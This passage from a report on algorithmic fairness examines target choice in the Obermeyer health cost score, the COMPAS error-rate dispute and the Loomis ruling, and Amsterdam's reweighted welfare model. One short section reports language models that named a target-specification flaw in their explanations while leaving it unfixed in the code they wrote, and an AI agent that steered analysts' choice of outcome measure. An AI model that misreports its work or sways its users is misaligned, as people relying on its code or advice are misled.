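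Removing other features may do more good. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses data from the Obermeyer study to train simple and complex models on future cost, and then tests how well they identify patients with at least three chronic diseases. It concludes that when a developer has only a proxy to train on, leaving out some features can make a model both more accurate about real need and more equitable. A feature that helps to predict spending but has little to do with illness makes the model better at the wrong task. (A developer can also use a sensitive feature to correct a model deliberately in training, as Amsterdam did for its welfare checks.)

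### Three models with different targets

To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models the same way on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

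| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to illness raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 26.7%. This result is a better guide than the simulation to what a developer could achieve, because these models used only information available at the time of prediction. The three models were fairly similar by most other measures, so someone choosing between them on predictive performance could easily have overlooked the effect on Black patients.

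### The case for predicting cost

Cost has advantages as a target. Insurance claims record it in a consistent form, whereas no single number captures a person's health. Some users also want to predict spending itself. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) says such predictions can inform decisions about pricing, reserves and the allocation of financial resources, but warns that predicted spending alone may be a poor way to choose who gets extra care.

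Hospitals used this score to choose who got extra care. They also hoped to save money, which was a reason to predict cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care-management programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about savings would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs. Predicting illness would serve that hospital almost as well as predicting total cost, since the patients ranked highest by the illness model accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model.

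Illness is also an imperfect target. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) distinguishes two assumptions behind the score: that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, and that they cost the most. Predicting illness instead of cost removes only the second assumption. Some very sick patients may gain much less from an extra nurse than some patients with milder conditions.

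*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) identifies another problem that better labels cannot fully solve. Records show how ill people became under the treatment they received, but a doctor deciding whether to offer a patient treatment needs to know how ill the patient would become without it.

### The developer's reply and revision

UnitedHealth Group said that its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It added that health systems and doctors could address the gaps in care that the software identified. In *Unabashed Bias*, Omar describes this response as defending the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose while calling on customers to look after underserved patients.

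The first part of the reply is true, but it does not help a hospital that bought the product to find patients in need. Doctors' review of the scores was also a weaker safeguard than the system's defenders suggested, as was British officers' review of face matches. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%.

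The developer responded more constructively in private, repeating the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide after Obermeyer and colleagues shared their results. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's features and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The change was a first step towards a revised product, and the researchers hoped that other companies would make similar changes.

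In an October 2019 letter, New York's financial regulator and health commissioner told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Progress elsewhere seems to have been slow. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He also said that many models that predict cost were still presented as predicting "health risks" or "health needs".

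### How teams choose a target

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports how 15 data scientists in health care and education said they had chosen their targets. They usually had to make do with whatever data existed. Several had firm minimums for accuracy, such as an AUROC of 0.7, but were more flexible about whether the target measured what they cared about. One had planned to predict heart complications in people with diabetes but switched to kidney function because the complications were hard to predict. The new target was closely related to some of the model's features, which made good results easier to get. He accepted this because he was only demonstrating a method, and said he would worry more about it if the model were used in a clinic. A reader who saw only the final accuracy figure would not know that the target had changed.

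Teams can now also let AI choose the target, which is another way the choice can go unexamined. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for prediction tasks, including one based on synthetic patient records from the Obermeyer study. In that task, the correct target was what a patient would cost without the care programme. Patients who enrolled may have cost less because the programme helped them, so a model trained on everyone's recorded costs could wrongly treat similar patients as low-risk.

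Without guidance, none of the 180 usable answers from six older models handled this correctly, and only 3 of 150 from five newer ones did. In 60 of those 150, the model mentioned the problem in its explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the request included how the programme affected costs and how the hospital would use the predictions, the newer models almost always got it right. The error would probably change few scores in this dataset, since under 1% of patients were enrolled, but it could be serious in child welfare, where intervention is more common. Even the correct answers predicted cost, which Zhang and Coston acknowledge is an imperfect proxy for need.

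They also cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. If analysts can be influenced this easily, a report should explain why the team chose its target.

### What to disclose about a target

The entry for the target that the standard model card lacks could be short. For this score, it might have contained the following:

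| What to state | Entry for the cost score |
|---|---|
| What the target measures | Total medical spending in the following year |
| What it stands for | Need for extra care, assuming that sicker patients cost more and benefit more |
| Who is under-recorded | People who get less care than they need, including many Black, poor and rural patients |
| Which alternatives the developer tried | Avoidable cost and active chronic conditions, with results for each by race |

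The developer could have written the first two entries from the start. For the others, it needed to compare scores with illness by race, and its quick replication suggests that it already had suitable data for this.

In *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, Obermeyer (2025) proposed that regulators test whether an AI system predicts what its maker says it predicts, using new data that represent the whole population. He co-founded a company that evaluates medical AI, so he has an interest in such testing. This test would identify a cost model sold as a measure of health. A model labelled as a cost model would pass, and the hospital would still have to notice that cost was the wrong basis for choosing patients, though the label would make that easier.

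*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than one it should not be predicting, such as race or the wrong illness. For a care-management score, a hospital could test whether the score predicts serious illness better than it predicts high spending. The test works only for yes-or-no outcomes, and failing it is inconclusive. Someone must also first name the outcome that the model might be predicting by mistake.

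## COMPAS in the courts: intended use and competing measures of fairness

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely a defendant or offender is to commit another crime. Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed it in 1998 for staff who supervise and treat offenders. American judges later began to see its scores when deciding whether to release people before trial and how to sentence them, a use Northpointe had not planned.

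### What a score means

COMPAS draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, according to the US investigative news organisation ProPublica. Most of the questions measure needs, such as help with housing or drug use. The risk score uses only six inputs, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*.

The software gives separate scores for the risk of any new offence and of a violent one. Each runs from 1 to 10 and ranks the person against a norm group, a sample of offenders whom agencies across the United States assessed in 2004 and 2005. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that 60% of the norm group look riskier than a person who scores 4, and 30% look less risky. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

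A score is therefore a rank, not a probability, and "low" means low compared with other offenders. In the Florida data described below, 31% of defendants with low scores had a new arrest within two years. By default, the software compares women with women and men with men, so the same score can represent different risks for a woman and a man. The 2012 guide explained fairly clearly how to read a score, but Northpointe had removed that section by 2017, according to the legal scholar Leah Wisser, cited in *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020).

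According to the guide's introduction, COMPAS is meant to inform decisions about the "placement, supervision and case management of offenders". The introduction mentions pretrial services and probation, but not sentence length. As evidence of performance, the guide gives AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74 from studies in Michigan, New York and California. It also reports that Northpointe found no significant differences in predictive validity between ethnic groups in Michigan. Its section on predictive validity doesn't include false positive rates or PPV.

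### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against Black people. A companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, sets out the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly for pretrial release decisions. They then searched court and jail records for new arrests.

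To calculate error rates, they used data on 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up and counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. They chose this cut-off because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
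| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. Raising the cut-off to 8 lowered the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but increased the ratio between them.

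Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair because a medium or high score was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this standard predictive parity, meaning equal PPV, and agrees that COMPAS roughly met it. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that COMPAS was also well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates.

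The two sides largely agreed on the numbers. ProPublica had itself published the PPV figures of 63% and 59%, and said the score was correct at roughly the same rate for both races. It had also found that COMPAS ranked defendants equally well within each race, with a concordance (a measure closely related to AUROC) of about 62% for both. A report that gave only AUROC and PPV by race would have been accurate but would not have shown the gap in false positive rates.

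### Why both sets of figures can be right

Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score with equal positive predictive value across the groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. This follows from the definitions of these measures alone.

Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p, so that pN of them reoffend. If FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, then the number it correctly flags is pN × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

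FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only p/(1 − p) differs on the right, so their false positive rates must differ. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 260 |
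| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The group with the lower base rate has fewer reoffenders to flag. With PPV fixed, it also has fewer wrong flags and more people who do not reoffend, so a smaller share of those people are wrongly flagged.

The formula makes some imbalance unavoidable in Broward County, but it does not explain the whole gap between the false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Part of the gap exists because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. If it had flagged 72% of both, with the same PPVs and base rates, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 32%. Northpointe could therefore correctly argue that equal PPV ruled out equal error rates, but not that it required error rates this unequal.

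Black defendants' longer criminal records also don't fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

### Choosing a measure

A developer can decide which measure to equalise, but each choice has a drawback. Chouldechova estimates that keeping PPV equal while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% in ProPublica's data. She suggests it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. That could bring the error rates much closer together, but two people with the same score could then get different labels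 because of their race.

The best choice depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone flagged as high risk a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added a year, ProPublica's rates would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend served, on average, over two and a half months more than their white counterparts.

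Suppose instead that a high score led to a place on a drug treatment programme. A false positive would waste some money and time, but a false negative would deprive someone of help, and COMPAS missed 48% of white reoffenders. White defendants would then have reason to complain about the same error rates. A change of use can therefore turn a defensible fairness choice into a poor one. PPV may be the most useful measure for a probation officer deciding whom to see more often, as it is for a nurse responding to an alert, but a defendant facing a longer sentence has good reason to care more about the false positive rate.

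A report on a risk score should therefore state which measure the developer favoured, for what use, and why, and give the other measures for each group at every cut-off in use. Northpointe could have written that it preferred equal PPV because a score should mean the same thing for everyone. A county could then have seen the disadvantages of that preference and decided whether to accept them, without waiting for journalists to request the data.

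### Arrests as a record of crime

All of these figures count new arrests, not new crimes. Northpointe described the score as predicting a new offence within two years, but in a 2009 study it counted arrests that led to fingerprinting and a charge. Many crimes go unsolved. Chouldechova cites FBI figures from 2015 showing that police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people counted as false positives in Broward County may therefore have reoffended without being arrested.

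Counting only the reoffenders police catch would distort comparisons between groups less if police were equally likely to catch reoffenders from each. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one and 60% in the other. The records would show base rates of 40% and 30%, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. A developer who tested the score on those records could report equal PPV for the two groups without knowing whether the score's predictions of actual reoffending were equally reliable.

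Arrest is a proxy for crime, much as spending was a proxy for illness. ProPublica's false positive rates and Northpointe's PPVs are both calculated from arrest records, so the proxy can undermine both. Neither measure can establish whether COMPAS treats equally dangerous people equally.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

The question of intended use reached the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 2016. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The trial court received a presentence report on his background, with his COMPAS results attached. He scored high for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

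The report cautioned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison an offender. The prosecutor nevertheless presented the scores as factors in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences of four and seven years, each divided between prison and supervision.

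A model card would have listed sentencing as out of scope. Loomis's judge already had a similar warning, in the same document as the scores, but the scores were still used in the argument about prison.

Loomis argued that using COMPAS had violated his right to due process because he could not check whether its secret formula was accurate, because the score described groups rather than him as an individual, and because it took his gender into account. Writing for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use the scores.

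Judges may consider a COMPAS score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

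These rules are hard to apply together. When a judge concludes that an offender cannot live safely in the community, the usual alternative is prison, so a score that influences the judgment about safety also influences the decision to imprison. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) identifies a broader conflict. The court praised risk scores for their potential to improve sentencing, which they can do only by changing sentences, but it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

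### The written warning

The court also required every presentence report containing a COMPAS score to list these limits on its use, along with five cautions.

| What the judge must be told | What the judge would still not know |
|---|---|
| The developer has treated COMPAS as proprietary and so has not disclosed how it weighs factors or calculates scores | Which facts made this defendant's score high |
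| Scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual | What share of people with this score reoffend |
| Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk | How large the difference is, by which measure and at which cut-off |
| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change | How well the scores predict reoffending in Wisconsin |
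| The developer intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | What weight, if any, a score deserves at sentencing |

The warning covers intended use and the lack of local validation, but it contains no performance figures, so a judge cannot learn from it how often a high score is wrong. In Broward County, only 20% of defendants with medium or high scores for violence were arrested for a new violent crime within two years. A judge would have learned more from that figure than from a general caution about group data, which applies to every statistical prediction.

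However, the caution about group data addresses a real misunderstanding. Bradley quotes Wisconsin's Department of Corrections as explaining that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the software in about 10% of cases.

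The missing validation study is harder to excuse, because Wisconsin had chosen COMPAS for statewide use in 2012 and four years later had not finished checking whether the scores worked there. Results elsewhere were mixed. A New York study found the accuracy of the general score satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates, while a 2010 study found that the general score reached the conventional AUROC standard of 0.70 but the violence score did not. Bradley wrote that the court was in no position to judge the scientific reliability of this research. That is a fair reason not to endorse any one study, but it left trial judges to assess the same research in less time.

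The court expected the warning to change as evidence accumulated. For instance, if Wisconsin completed a validation study, the warning could drop that caution or explain the results.

equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the company's own account of the ruling, appeared under a headline announcing that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. It quoted the condition that judges observe the limitations and cautions. But for a developer whose product was designed for another purpose, the ruling was evidently good news. Wisconsin was not alone in attaching the scores to presentence reports, as a Michigan corrections manual, *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), shows.

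### The secret formula

Northpointe treats its method of calculating scores as a trade secret. A rival could copy the formula if it were published. The court told Loomis that he did not need the formula to challenge his score. The report attached to his file listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his earlier arrests, which he could check for errors. He had the same copy as the judge and could argue that other facts made the score misleading.

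*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the court never addressed Loomis's inability to see how much each answer had affected his score. This is a strong objection, because a defendant who finds that the report lists twelve earlier arrests instead of ten can correct the number but cannot tell whether the correction would move him from high risk to medium. Without the weights, he also cannot argue that the formula gives too much importance to something irrelevant to his case.

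Secrecy also hampered the court. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. Bradley accepted the use of gender without settling the question, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate. Northpointe's 2012 guide supports the state's claim that the software compared men with men, but does not rule out that the formula also used gender in another way.

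In a separate opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The judges repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe, its developer, had asked to submit a brief on the tool's history and accuracy. The court refused without giving a reason, which Abrahamson thought was a mistake.

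Even the list of inputs is hard to establish from public statements. According to the 2012 guide, the general risk scale has 25 questionnaire items, while equivant later described six inputs. Both could be true if some inputs combine several items. The 2015 edition of the guide, which Bradley cites, describes the scores as mostly reflecting criminal history, with limited use of factors such as criminal associates and drug use. Northpointe mentioned education and employment when it outlined the formula to ProPublica in 2016. In 2018 equivant accused academic researchers of a serious error for writing that the risk score had 137 inputs. The company was entitled to correct them, but publishing a list would have made the mistake much less likely.

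COMPAS's secret formula may add little accuracy. Abrahamson cites a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and others in which a model with only four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. The researchers whom equivant criticised in 2018 had reported similar accuracy from a very short scale. The company replied that they had probably built and tested the scale on the same data, which would overstate its accuracy, and that matching COMPAS only confirmed that COMPAS was valid. If a simple public formula does predict equally well, though, a court could use it with little loss of accuracy, and defendants could examine it.

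Trade secrecy does not justify withholding error rates. ProPublica calculated those of COMPAS from scores and public records without seeing the formula, and a competitor could not reconstruct the formula's weights from a false positive rate.

### Whether judges act on warnings

There seems to be no direct test of whether the Wisconsin warning changes sentences. Studies of other risk scores suggest that judges respond to scores, but not always as designers expect. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined sentencing in Virginia after the state introduced a risk score. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But they often showed leniency to young defendants whom the tool rated as high risk, and they used the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in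 public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that in a randomised trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, showing judges a score before pretrial decisions had little overall effect on those decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. If judges often set scores aside, a weak warning may do less harm than critics fear. But high scores may still have affected individual defendants, even if the average effect was near zero.

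More information about a score may not help either. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes interviews with eight judges who saw explanations of how a defendant's pretrial score would have changed if some fact about him had been different. Once the judges understood that the explanations were hypothetical, they largely ignored them, and extra training made no difference. One judge reported being asked to defer to the tool, and a general warning would be unlikely to counteract such a request. The study was small, and it tested explanations of individual scores, not disclosure of how often the tool's scores are wrong overall.

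In addition to a warning, Abrahamson wanted to require any judge who considered a risk score to explain on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the sentence. Trial judges may not have time to do this, and they could not do it well without better figures from the developer. But an appeal court could use the explanation to check whether the judge had understood the score, which it cannot tell from a standard warning in the file.

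## Amsterdam's welfare check: features and a fairness constraint

Northpointe's guide to COMPAS contained no false positive rates, whereas Amsterdam tested for uneven errors when it built a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city began work on the model in 2019. It decided which errors it wanted to spread evenly across groups, and corrected the model when a test showed they were uneven. In a live pilot in 2023, the errors became uneven again, this time mostly at the expense of different groups, and the city dropped the project.

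The fullest account is a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped its model, Smart Check, would take over the first screening and flag fewer applications, with a larger share of them containing errors.

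According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much assistance has to repay the excess. City officials also knew how badly such systems could go wrong. The national government had resigned in 2021 after the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud, in a scandal that involved a risk-profiling algorithm.

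### Fifteen features instead of 315

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam had used a very different model. It scored the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients on 315 inputs, including age, gender, marital status, neighbourhood and command of Dutch, and investigators looked into about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model, found that the inputs also included caseworkers' subjective impressions. WIRED illustrated this with an imaginary single mother whose caseworker had judged her clothing, make-up or hairstyle "unsuitable for job application".

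Even with all this information, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection, by Rotterdam's own evaluation. If checking 100 people at random found fraud in 10, checking 100 people picked by the model would find it in 15. Margaret Mitchell, the model card proposal's lead author, looked at the model's performance curve and called it "essentially random guessing". Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age or district, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results, as WIRED reported.

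Amsterdam used 15 features, which covered an applicant's address and housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age because it thought they could lead to bias, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. It had first considered using year of birth, but removed it after benefit recipients objected.

The type of model also made Smart Check easier to inspect. Rotterdam's model added up 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so the effect of one answer could depend on many others. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns roughly how much each value of each feature should add to or subtract from the score. Staff could therefore see which facts had raised an applicant's score, whereas Eric Loomis could not see which had raised his.

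The city left nationality out of the model but still needed to know applicants' nationality to test the model for bias. A report should therefore distinguish the sensitive features a model uses to score people from those the developer used to test or adjust it.

### Choosing which errors to equalise

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a judgement that the city admitted was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, raised the concern that if investigators had been too quick to find fault with one ethnic group, the model could learn the same bias.

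In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures for the original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 14% | 18% |
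| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (one minus PPV) | 40% | 33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted each group to bear an equal burden of needless investigations. The city thought the last measure focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

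This was a reasonable choice, and the city explained it. The measure is also practical, because calculating it requires rechecking only the people the model flagged. Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people the model did not flag needed no investigation.

Equal false positive shares would still leave innocent non-Dutch applicants more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch ones. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, the current Dutch figure, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in her application would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one, because the same number of wrongful flags per 100 applicants would have been spread over fewer innocent people.

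By the city's measure, the original model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which developers rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

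### How reweighting changes a model

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose it had 1,000 past investigations, 500 of people with Western nationalities and 500 of people with non-Western ones, and investigators had found a problem in 200 of the Western cases and 300 of the non-Western ones. A standard formula gives weights that make problems equally common in both groups.

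| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, no problem | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

Now suppose that 400 of these people had several addresses on file, 300 of them non-Western, and that investigators found a problem in 190 of the 300 non-Western cases and 50 of the 100 Western ones, or 60% overall. A model trained on the original data would give someone with several addresses a score of about 0.60. With the weights, the share with a problem falls to 55%. Smart Check's threshold was 0.56, so a model trained on the weighted data would no longer flag people merely for having several addresses. Most of the people no longer flagged would be non-Western, even though nationality is not an input to the model.

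With the correction, the model would also stop flagging the 240 people with several addresses who did have a problem. The city could instead have set a higher threshold for non-Western applicants, but it would then have had to consult each person's nationality when deciding whom to investigate, whereas reweighting requires nationality only in training.

The standard reweighting formula equalises how common the outcome is across groups in the training data. In an example from *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes a software toolkit, women in an income dataset are about 20 percentage points less likely than men to have a high income, and reweighting brings the gap close to zero. Reweighting does not directly equalise wrongful flags, so the city had to test for that separately. In tests, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. Internal testing also showed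 a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers.

Other measures got worse. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this disparity grew too. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

An imperfect model cannot equalise every fairness measure when base rates differ, as the COMPAS dispute showed, but improving one measure does not have to worsen all the others. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants, for instance, would also have narrowed the gap in how often the model flagged each group. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in describing such tradeoffs as mathematically guaranteed.

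*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) finds in simulations that reweighting can be effective when the aim is to select groups at equal rates and the model selects too many people from one group and too few from another. In other conditions it can have undesirable effects, which are worst for small groups with high base rates. Overall accuracy and measures of equal selection do not reveal these effects, so the paper recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting. A report on a reweighted model should include both sets of figures.

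### The pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city says the pilot ran from April to August, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August.

| Stage | Nationality | Gender | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women | Not examined |
| Original model | Non-Dutch | Men | Parents |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men | Parents, by more than before |
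| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women | Parents |

The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage. In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The journalists also found that the model increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation.

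The city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. But it gives neither the number of applications flagged nor any error rates, so a reader cannot check this. The journalists' account is more detailed, but the comparison with caseworkers is uncertain in both. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The joint article, however, describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model.

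In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who had managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about another year to test and improve it.

### Why the correction did not last

When a model satisfies a fairness constraint in testing, that result applies only to the applicants it was tested on. Suppose the reweighted model flagged fewer people for having several addresses and more for having large savings. Whether wrongful flags were then evenly shared between groups would depend on how many people in each group had large savings and nothing wrong with their applications. Those numbers could easily differ between the applicants of 2021 and those of 2023, just as patients differed between the hospitals that used the Epic sepsis model.

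A more obvious difference between the training data and ordinary applications was that investigators had found a problem in more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. If 7% of applicants warranted investigation and nothing else differed, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of warranting it. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily removed the new bias.

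Reweighting alone cannot explain why the model disadvantaged women in the pilot. The city had not tried to correct for gender, and the reweighted model still disadvantaged men in tests. Something else must have contributed to the reversal, such as a change in the applicants or the investigators' judgements between the tests and the pilot, or chance.

The investigators' judgements determine which flags count as wrong. If investigators cleared Dutch applicants more readily than non-Dutch ones with similar papers, more of the flags against Dutch people would be recorded as mistakes. The model would then seem biased against Dutch applicants even if it treated everyone alike. The caseworkers' earlier errors had also appeared to affect women and Dutch nationals more, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

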